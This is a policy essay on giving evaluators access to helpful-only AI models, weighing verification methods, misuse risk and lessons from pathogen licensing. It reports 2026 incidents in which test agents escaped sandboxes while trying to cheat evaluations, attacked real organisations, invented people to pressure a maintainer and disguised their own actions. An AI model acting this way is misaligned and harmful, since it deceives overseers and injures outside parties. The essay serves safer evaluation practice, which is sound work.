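Random seeds can provide some of that assurance. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a seed is the number that determines those random choices. With the same weights, software, settings and seed, the model should produce nearly the same answer again, although running it on many processors at once can cause small differences. The evaluator can choose some answers at random and ask the developer to reproduce them. If the developer had altered one answer in ten, rerunning 30 would expose at least one alteration about 96% of the time. This works best for short answers, since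 a long task using outside tools may go differently each time. Seeds also don't reveal whether the developer used the wrong model, because that model would reproduce its own answers too.

#### Witnessed runs

A witnessed run, in which the evaluator watches the test on the developer's premises, guards against more of these problems. A witness can check the configuration before the test starts, see which runs fail and why, and ask for a rerun when a tool breaks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, and that evaluators have the same access as the developer's senior staff doing similar work. It also recommends a way to request more access during the review, so that evaluators can follow up on unexpected findings. Without one, a witness may notice something odd and have no right to investigate it.

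Even a careful witness can't tell by looking at a screen which weights a computer has loaded. Secure hardware could help with this. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system built on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even its owner can't secretly alter or look into. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator each encrypt what they want to keep secret (the model and the test) and send it to the secure environment.
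2. The environment decrypts both and calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. It runs the test and signs a statement that ties the two hashes to the result.
4. Anyone can later check the statement without seeing the model or the questions.

Keeping the questions secret from the developer also helps because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes, a developer who knew them could train its model to underperform on them.

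This technology has recently moved beyond small demonstrations. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first evaluation of a frontier-class proprietary model in which cryptography protected both the developer's secrets and the benchmark's. Any attempt by the model to change its weights or test environment would have changed the hash and stopped the run. The method has not yet been extended to the largest models, which need many machines working together. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), this kind of proof also assumes that the developer set up the secure environment correctly, and the infrastructure to run it at commercial scale does not yet exist.

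A matching hash proves which file ran, but not that the file was a good helpful-only model. A snapshot that still refused some requests, or that lost ability when the developer removed its refusals, would pass the check. An evaluator can look for both problems by mixing harmless tasks into the test, comparing the scores with the public model's, and confirming that the logs contain few refusals.

With these precautions, having the developer run the tests can replace direct access when the set of tasks is fixed. This could also work when the helpful-only model is used to attack another model, with the evaluator choosing the goals and the developer's model writing the attacks. The evaluator may then have to persuade one company to attack another company's product, and both companies may object.

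### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access is the most powerful alternative, but it carries the same danger that makes developers cautious about sharing helpful-only models. An evaluator who can train a model on data of their choice can train it to stop refusing, which produces something close to a helpful-only model. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless list helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning as separate kinds of access.

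In some ways fine-tuning is riskier than a helpful-only model. An evaluator can use it to improve a model's dangerous skills as well as to remove its refusals. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's training data and the methods it reveals could help an attacker if they leaked. Letting the evaluator train the model remotely, on the developer's servers, limits the risk of theft but not of misuse.

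A developer that gives evaluators fine-tuning access could screen their training data and reject anything that seems likely to weaken refusals. If the screening worked, the access would be safer, but it could no longer replace a helpful-only model. Fine-tuning also takes skill, and a clumsy attempt can damage the model, so a low score afterwards may reflect poor fine-tuning rather than the model's ability. A developer willing to accept the risk of unfiltered fine-tuning has little reason to withhold a helpful-only model, which it can prepare and check itself.

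Giving evaluators fine-tuning access makes sense when the developer already sells it to customers. Those customers can modify the model, so an evaluator who tests only the standard version will miss part of the risk.

### Where no substitute is good enough

Evaluators can usually find an adequate attacker or judge elsewhere, so the main reason to give them a helpful-only model is to let them test that model itself. Even then, the developer can answer many questions by running a well-verified test, such as how many of 500 laboratory problems the model can solve.

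Having a developer's employee approve and enter every question works much less well for open-ended investigation. When biologists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, each question depended on the previous answer, so nobody could have written all the questions beforehand. The same is true when a tester sees a model fail at an early step and wants to try another prompt. Going through an employee could turn an hour's exploration into days, and it shows the developer exactly what the evaluator suspects.

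The developer could speed things up by letting the evaluator use the helpful-only model in person, under supervision. This may be safer than remote access, but it still gives the evaluator access to a helpful-only model, so it isn't a substitute for that access.

So there is no good substitute for a helpful-only model when an evaluator needs to explore freely what a new closed model can do in a field where its ordinary version refuses. This need is narrower than the demand for access by default suggests. But mistakes do the most harm here, because open-ended work is how evaluators find dangers that nobody thought to include in a fixed test.

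## The risks of misuse, theft and accidents

Giving an evaluator an unrestricted model to explore freely can cause harm in four ways. The evaluator may misuse the model. Someone else may steal the evaluator's login or the model's weights. The model may attack real people or systems during a well-intentioned test. The test results may leak, including any dangerous answers they contain.

Each of these risks needs its own precautions. Vetting evaluators reduces misuse but doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test. A sealed network contains the model, though an evaluator could still copy down its answers by hand. The risks also depend on the form of access. A helpful-only model that only exchanges text with an evaluator can give dangerous help, but it has no tools to attack a server itself.

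In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with help from 39 experts. They distinguish deliberate exploitation, unintentional compromise and misbehaviour by the model itself, and focus on the risks that people cause. Within four months of the paper's publication in May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed serious cases of misbehaving models.

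### Misuse and the number of people with access

The earlier calculation for organisations that hold a model also works for individuals. If each person with access abuses it in a given year with probability *q*, independently of everyone else, the chance of at least one abuse among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 0.1%, the chance is about 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000. Nobody has measured *q*, so these figures show only how the risk grows with the number of people.

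Monitoring can lower the risk by deterring abuse or stopping it before it does harm. If it stops a share *d* of abuses, *q*(1 − *d*) replaces *q* in the formula. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one abuse that monitoring fails to stop.

| People with access | No monitoring | Monitoring stops 80% | Monitoring stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
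| 2,000 | 86% | 33% | 10% |

Monitoring would have to stop 97.5% of abuses to make a group of 2,000 as safe as an unmonitored group of 50. Small groups are also easier to monitor, because a reviewer can read much of what ten people ask a model.

However, evaluators are harder to monitor than customers. A customer who asks for help with a dangerous pathogen stands out, but an evaluator may ask the same question as part of the job. A reviewer can compare the logs with an agreed test plan and flag anything outside it. This works well for a fixed set of tasks but poorly for open-ended exploration, where evaluators most need a helpful-only model.

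The formula also ignores how people come to have access. People who want a dangerous model have a reason to apply, so *q* may be higher among applicants than among people who joined a developer for other reasons. The formula assumes that colleagues are independent, but one careless organisation can produce several abuses. It also counts a borrowed password and an attempted biological attack as one abuse each. If only one person in a million would attempt a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that someone would attempt one is 0.2% among 2,000 people and 0.005% among 50. Whether those risks are acceptable depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much the model would help.

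### Stolen logins and leaked weights

A thief with an evaluator's login can use the model until somebody notices. Hurel and colleagues cite the example of attackers who stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. Google reported in August 2025 that the attackers had used the tokens to extract large volumes of data. The theft involved no restricted AI model, but a trusted outside firm held credentials for other companies' systems, a weakness that evaluators could share. Hurel and colleagues also warn about accounts that stay active after a project ends, which a thief could use without anyone noticing.

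The closest precedent for a failure of vetted access is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and its weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could no longer limit who used the model, because a developer can't recall files that people have downloaded. This is a strong reason to keep a helpful-only model on the developer's servers, where the developer can cancel an evaluator's account. Nearly every proposal for evaluator access keeps the model there.

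Even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a model can still be copied through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. A helpful-only model would be a better source of dangerous material than the public version, which refuses to supply it. But distillation takes many queries, so a cap on each evaluator's use would make it difficult.

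Developers also face theft by their own staff. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputers.

### OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face

The three main disclosures of 2026 concerned accidents. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing uploads. The agent then gained higher privileges, moved through the internal network and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

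OpenAI acknowledged that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI at first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

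OpenAI says its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the evaluation was testing cyber ability. The prototype may still have had its refusal training, so it was not necessarily a helpful-only model. The company's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing, according to Gioino.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic and an outside evaluation firm, Irregular, were running them through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker hunts for a hidden piece of data.

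Anthropic had told the models that their environments were sealed, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and another scanned about 9,000 targets. The package also ran on those systems before it was removed, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026). Anthropic called this a failure of containment, unlike the OpenAI case, in which the models had broken out of isolation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

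The scale formula applies to test runs as well as to people. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is roughly one in 47,000, but even a rate that low is little reassurance to an organisation that runs this many tests.

Anthropic said in July that the models had run without the classifiers and safety monitoring that it uses on public versions. That does not establish whether they were helpful-only. The company disclosed the fourth case after that statement, and the configuration in that case is unclear. In September Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Human error made these cases possible, but the models also failed to stop when they had reason to.

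### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's own incident matters most for the question of access, because AISI is an outside evaluator. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

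In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

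AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance. It also found that its own set-up contributed to the misbehaviour, because some prompts misled agents into believing they couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for attacks or deception. But agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

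AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it could resume most of its work after making three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

- Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what agents can reach.
- New monitoring watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
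- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

AISI lost about two months of its most important cyber testing because of the accident. Tighter controls can also make tests less realistic. For example, the Astra models had to attack Zero Energy without tools from the web.

### Whether missing safeguards caused the accidents

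| Incident | Who ran the test | Internet access | Safeguards | Helpful-only model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked, but the models broke out | Deployment safeguards off | Unclear |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | Classifiers and monitoring off | Unclear |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Unclear | Open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
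| AISI | AISI | Open on purpose | Cyber classifiers off | Probably not |

AISI's summary mentions only disabled classifiers, and OpenAI describes the tests the same way. AISI also says it hadn't thought explicit prohibitions necessary for models "with alignment training". This suggests that the models had their ordinary training, including training to refuse.

Missing safeguards probably contributed, but nobody can say how much. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards as one of five possible factors. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", without naming a case. AISI's summary includes no runs with the classifiers on, so its numbers can't isolate the classifiers' effect.

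The numbers do show that other causes matter. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Both had their cyber classifiers off, so something else must explain why Mythos misbehaved so much more often. (Part of the difference may be chance, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.)

Classifiers would very likely have prevented some of this, but mainly by stopping the tests themselves. Anthropic's cyber classifiers interrupt such tests so consistently that an agent would seldom get far enough to attack anyone. An evaluator who needs to know what a model can do therefore has to turn them off and rely on containment. Classifiers designed to detect hacking might also have missed some of what happened at AISI, such as a polite message from an invented colleague.

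A helpful-only model might behave worse than these models did, since it lacks training to decline harmful acts. It might also behave much the same, because refusal training mostly concerns what a user asks for, and these agents chose harmful methods that nobody had asked for. Until someone runs both versions through the same sealed test, evaluators should assume that a helpful-only agent is at least as likely as a refusal-trained one to choose harmful methods.

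Keeping unrestricted models in-house wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a developer's own test. But having more testers means more environments that someone could misconfigure. The evidence therefore supports requiring any organisation that runs such agents, including the developer, to show that its environment is secure.

Accidents also happen outside hacking tests. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing reported OpenAI agents that had probed Australian government systems and other websites between March and September. The agents seemed to be looking for public health statistics and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they couldn't retrieve something, they used outside services to get around their sandbox's limits. They also gained access to some staging environments, where organisations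 test websites before launch. The investigation used only public data, which doesn't show whether the agents had safeguards off.

### Leaked results

The danger of a leaked result depends mostly on how detailed it is. An attacker who sees a score learns roughly what the model can do. A full transcript from a helpful-only model may contain a working exploit or laboratory protocol that safeguards are meant to block, which the attacker could then use without access to the model. Transcripts from ordinary models are usually less dangerous because the model has refused or left out details.

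The logs that make a test trustworthy would also do the most damage if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A single break-in at such an evaluator could expose results about several companies' models.

Carelessness alone can cause a leak. Hurel and colleagues describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Claude open to anyone. The folder held a fairly mundane list of websites to use or avoid, and there was no evidence of malicious use. Exposing a folder of biology transcripts would have been far worse. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving full transcripts on the developer's servers and taking away only scores and redacted extracts.

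### What people can already do without access

A rough formula for the marginal risk of evaluator access, measured as added harm per year, is

*n* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × (*H*ₙ − *H*ₐ)

The first three terms give the expected number of abuses that monitoring fails to stop. *H*ₙ is the harm that an abuser could do with the new unrestricted model, and *H*ₐ is the harm the same person could do with the best tool already available. If the two are equal, evaluator access adds no expected harm, however many people have it.

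For many kinds of harm, the models criminals can already get are close substitutes for a helpful-only model. In 2023, criminals were using WormGPT, built on a freely available model, to write phishing messages and malware. Safeguarded models have helped them too. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude's coding tool to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Someone with such aims has little reason to pass a background check and work under observation when an open-weight model would be good enough.

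Open-weight models can also cause this kind of accident. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) cites the security firm Frontier Security as saying that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, broke out of a British government cyber-testing environment. Defenders use open-weight models too. The research firm Forrester reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack on its systems, and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. The defenders had to contend with restrictive safeguards, even though the attacking models had run with reduced ones.

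The reply is that a frontier model's unrestricted version is dangerous because the model is more capable than those freely available. Nobody would steal access to a model that was no better than a free download. An evaluator who abused an unrestricted GPT-6 Astra when it was new would probably have had an ability that no downloadable model had, since even GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the Zero Energy network. In the formula, *H*ₐ would have been small for that task and *H*ₙ large.

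This reply is correct about new models, but their lead over open-weight models doesn't last. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as AISI found, most of the added danger from a helpful-only model in that field will disappear within a year of its release. The added danger is greatest before release, when outside tests are also most useful because the developer can still change its plans. For those tests, it makes sense to admit very few people and watch them closely. Sharing a year-old helpful-only model is much easier to justify, and the model may still be good enough to attack newer models in automated red teaming.

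### Staff who already run models without safeguards

Another argument for low marginal risk is that many people at the developers already use such models. Gioino reports that at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning said companies often run their most powerful models with important safeguards off. Chan said that models inside the companies hadn't necessarily had much safety testing. The day before, Chan and Manning had published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

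This helps the case for outsiders more when many staff already have access. With the assumed *q* of 0.1%, 2,000 employees would commit an average of two abuses a year, and adding 50 equally trustworthy evaluators would raise that to 2.05. If only 50 employees had access, the same evaluators would double the expected number of abuses. A developer that rejects outside access as too risky should therefore be willing to say how many of its employees have access.

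The comparison has limits even then. Staff who work with safeguards off may be using models that still refuse, so their number doesn't measure how many people can use a helpful-only version. Chan and Manning also presented internal use as a danger. If it is one, the developer could reduce the total risk by cutting the number of employees with access before adding evaluators. Revoking access for 50 employees who don't need a helpful-only model would offset the misuse risk from giving access to 50 evaluators, if both groups were equally trustworthy and well monitored.

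## How research on dangerous pathogens is licensed and where it failed

Since 2003, the United States has licensed research on anthrax, plague, Ebola and other select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law lets only registered laboratories and cleared people hold. The licensing relies on the kinds of checks that people now propose for evaluators. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles threats to human health, runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture, which handles threats to animals and plants.

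Until 2001, federal rules covered shipping these agents but not possessing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching unit on biosecurity, explains that the USA PATRIOT Act, signed seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, was the first law to regulate possession. The Act barred "restricted persons", such as people with criminal records, from holding select agents. A June 2002 law built the licensing system around that ban.

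### How a laboratory gets and keeps a licence

A university team that wants to study plague sends the programme a form describing the building, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit. If they approve, the team gets a certificate that, under US federal regulations (eCFR), lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and named activities. The team must ask again before adding a room or starting a new line of work.

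The university must also name a responsible official, who answers for compliance and has the authority to enforce it. This person must be physically present at the site, inspect every registered room each year, and tell the government immediately when someone loses access and why. If the official leaves, work can continue only under a replacement the government has already cleared.

Every member of the team, and anyone else who could get hold of the bacteria, needs individual approval. The FBI runs an electronic records check, which the law calls a security risk assessment, to look for specific disqualifications, including serious convictions, unlawful drug use and unlawful presence in the country. The government can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years. Cleaners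 and repair workers without approval need an approved escort whenever they could reach the bacteria.

The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a category called Tier 1 for the most dangerous agents, including plague, and set extra security rules for them. The university must assess each person's suitability before granting access to a Tier 1 agent and keep assessing it afterwards. Staff must report worrying incidents or conditions in themselves and their colleagues, and attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. The laboratory needs intrusion alarms and at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they do. Only people with specific permission can enter outside normal hours.

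The team must keep an inventory of everything in long-term storage, with details such as the strain, the number of containers, and who moved them and when. For toxins, the inventory also gives the remaining quantity. The team must recount its stock when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss. It must also record every entry to the laboratory.

The team needs approval for each transfer of plague samples from another laboratory, and the approval expires after 30 days. The team must confirm receipt within two business days and report a package that is more than 48 hours late. Government inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any record. If any material is lost, is stolen or escapes containment, the laboratory must report it immediately and send a full form within a week, even if the material has since been found.

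### The figures for 2024

The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered sites at the end of the year | 230 |
| Sites registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People cleared for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Access approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused access as restricted persons | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
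| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The FBI check turned away 18 applicants, or about one in every 235 decided. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment, and one had a legal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed and lost. None was listed as a suspected terrorist. The check may also deter people who know they would fail it, but an annual count of refusals can't measure this effect.

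Eight of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors, such as vials that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material after reporting it. The programme referred all nine to the FBI, along with five other security matters, including a trespasser who never reached the registered area and a suspected phishing email.

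"Release" covers a needle-stick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, as well as an escape from the building. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. Many of these laboratories test samples from patients and find out only later that they have handled a select agent, so licensing does little to protect their staff.

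The programme reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the general public since 2003. This does not rule out that some workers fell ill and recovered.

The programme's supervision also depends on Congress funding it. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reports that it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 and sent 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. A 43-day government shutdown caused 19 of the 20 delays. Anyone designing a licence should plan for periods when the licensing office is closed.

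### The anthrax letters and a cleared insider

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and members of Congress. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* counts 22 people infected, five of whom died. The investigation lasted more than eight years. emptywheel's *DOJ Anthrax Report Working Thread* (2010) quotes its conclusion that Bruce Ivins acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

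As part of the case against Ivins, investigators matched genetic features of the spores in the letters to a flask he kept. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that this link was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested and that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Their committee reviewed only the biological, physical and chemical evidence, not the handwriting, the behavioural evidence or the rest of the detective work, so its finding does not settle whether Ivins was guilty.

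If Ivins did send the letters, the failure was in vetting rather than physical security, because the Army had given him the spores to work with. A federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts to read his sealed psychiatric records and work out what had gone wrong. When the findings came out in March 2011, Lawfare reported that the panel had concluded that his decades-long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. According to Good Morning America, the panel also found that the disqualifying information was in his medical record and that staff could have seen it if they had looked.

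The panel had the advantage of hindsight, because its members knew whose file they were reading. A security officer in the 1990s would have seen one scientist among hundreds who was apparently good at his job. Colleagues knew Ivins as a man who juggled for laughs and played the organ in church. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, told reporters that the panel had been very impressed by Ivins's ability to "wall-off" parts of his life, according to The Washington Times (2011). Any system that relies on colleagues to report what they notice will have trouble detecting someone who can do this.

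The finding about the clearance holds whether or not Ivins was guilty. The Army gave him access to anthrax for years, and nobody responsible for his clearance read the relevant records. The panel also believed that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment, shortly before his death, had prevented a mass shooting.

The FBI check did not exist when the letters were posted, and it probably wouldn't have stopped Ivins if it had. The law disqualifies people if a court has found them mentally incapable or the authorities have committed them to an institution. Ordinary psychiatric treatment doesn't count and wouldn't show up in an electronic search of criminal and court records. Ivins kept working with select agents for several years after the checks began in 2003.

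The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents come closer to what the panel wanted. The panel made 14 recommendations, including that employers examine medical records more thoroughly and that nobody get a clearance without agreeing to release those records. The 2012 rules, which followed about a year and a half later, require a laboratory to have a procedure for assessing people before it grants them access. But they don't specify what the assessment must cover or require anyone to read a medical file.

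Reviewing scientists' medical files calls for caution because a scientist who expects an employer to read about therapy may avoid getting it. That could leave the laboratory with the same risk and the employer less likely to learn of it.

Investigators later used the laboratory's entry records to show that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone there at night shortly before the mailings. Nobody had acted on the pattern at the time. Today's rules on entry outside normal hours directly address such night work, although a trusted senior scientist might well have received permission.

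### Thomas Butler's missing plague samples

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria had gone missing and might have been stolen. Dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. After they questioned him, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later said that he didn't really know what had happened to them and that the agents had pressed him to sign.

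The inventory failed as a control because Butler's records couldn't establish whether the vials had been destroyed, mislaid or stolen. He had been cleared on his reputation as an expert with decades of experience, and nobody showed that he meant any harm. The current rules on possession, which took effect the following month, would have required him to log each vial's movements and explain any discrepancy in writing. Those records might have quickly shown what happened to the vials, if he had kept them up to date. The eight record-keeping losses of 2024 suggest that even registered laboratories sometimes fail to keep their records current.

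Prosecutors brought 69 charges against Butler. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the proper permit and labelling, and the other 44 concerned money from research contracts. He went to prison for two years.

The case also shows how enforcement can weaken another control, self-reporting. The programme depends on laboratories to report their own losses, and Butler's troubles began when he reported one. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general that the prosecution might discourage other scientists from this kind of research. More worryingly, researchers could also learn from the case to recount missing vials quietly before telling anyone.

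The programme seems to have avoided the worst of that. In 2024, laboratories sent it 282 reports of losses and releases. It suspended no registrations that year and referred one site for possible fines. Sites with serious problems can enter a voluntary plan to correct them. Laboratories are more likely to keep reporting if an honest mistake usually leads to a correction rather than a trial, though nobody can count the incidents they never report.

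### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, grew anthrax and irradiated it to kill it, so that other laboratories could use the dead spores to develop detectors and tests. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that some of the spores were alive. Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over about 12 years. The Defense Department found live spores in roughly half of the supposedly dead Dugway batches it tested. Nobody fell ill, but some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

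Dugway wrongly classified the spores as dead. No criminal was involved, and vetting had not failed. Select agent rules don't cover dead pathogens, since these can't infect anyone. Once Dugway classified a batch as dead, nearly all the other safeguards for live anthrax no longer applied to it. The packages didn't need approval, and the laboratories that received them didn't need to be registered or have cleared staff.

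The test for surviving spores was too weak to catch the error. Suppose, for illustration, that ten spores survive in a batch and the laboratory checks 5% of it for growth. If the survivors are scattered at random, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Spores that radiation has damaged but not killed may also recover after the test.

Extra rules hadn't prevented this. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies, including the Defense Department, added their own stricter safety, security and accountability programmes to the national ones. Ivins's institute and Dugway both belonged to the Army. More rules about who may enter a laboratory or how it stores live anthrax don't help if staff wrongly believe the anthrax is dead.

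The government changed the rules in January 2017. A laboratory must now validate its method of killing an agent and confirm the result with a test for survivors. The lead scientist signs a certificate that must accompany the material. If the method fails, the responsible official must investigate, and must tell the government immediately if the cause remains unknown or the material has already left the site. In 2024, regulators proposed a rule, published on GovInfo, to clarify these provisions and require people to report select agents they discover unexpectedly.

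| Case | Control that failed | Why the other controls didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 (if Ivins was guilty) | Vetting | He already had legitimate access to the spores |
| Butler's vials, 2003 | Inventory records | Without good records, nobody could tell a loss from a theft |
| Dugway, disclosed in 2015 | Confirmation that the spores were dead | Dead spores were exempt from most of the rules |

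### What the rules cost research

Scientists complained early on that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Casman and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They counted published papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, leaving out papers the rules wouldn't have affected, such as review articles. They then compared these counts to the research funding recorded in two federal grant databases.

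The field as a whole grew. After 2002 scientists published more papers a year, more of them worked on these pathogens, and more organisations collaborated. But funding grew much faster than output. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives the number of papers for each million dollars, including the figures for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
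|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Casman told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the cost of research had risen by perhaps a factor of five for anthrax and two for Ebola. *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, though no new security rules applied to them. Dividing the raw increases by that figure leaves an extra increase of about a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and only 1.5 for Ebola.

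Even the adjusted figures can't all be due to the rules. *Pathogen Security* objects that the study didn't consider the type of research being done or the rising prices laboratories paid. Dias, Casman and colleagues acknowledged that their data were uncertain.

Timing is also a problem, because the anthrax letters led to both the new rules and a surge in biodefence funding. Some of that money paid for buildings, equipment and newcomers to the field, and a grant can take years to produce a paper. Output per dollar would probably have fallen even if Congress had passed no security laws. The effect would probably be largest for anthrax, the pathogen used in the letters. Comparing anthrax with a single unregulated bacterium can't correct for this, because research on that bacterium received no similar surge in funding.

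The study shows that research on these pathogens became much more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from licensing. A better test would compare similarly funded laboratories doing similar work, some on regulated strains and others on unregulated ones, and count the hours their staff spend on compliance.

The programme's figures show some of the burden. In 2024 it dealt with 15 applications from prospective new sites. Twelve had arrived in earlier years, and one that it approved had been waiting since 2019. It also approved 960 changes to existing registrations, about four per site. More than half of these changed the description of work the programme had already approved. Research often goes in unplanned directions, and a site may have to file a form each time it does.

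Between 2015 and 2024, 105 sites gave up their registrations. The programme reports that the three that left in 2024 no longer needed the agents. Such departures may reduce useful research, but they also leave fewer places from which the agents could be stolen. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, calls for security measures that balance effectiveness against harm to legitimate work.

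### Inspectors who also run laboratories

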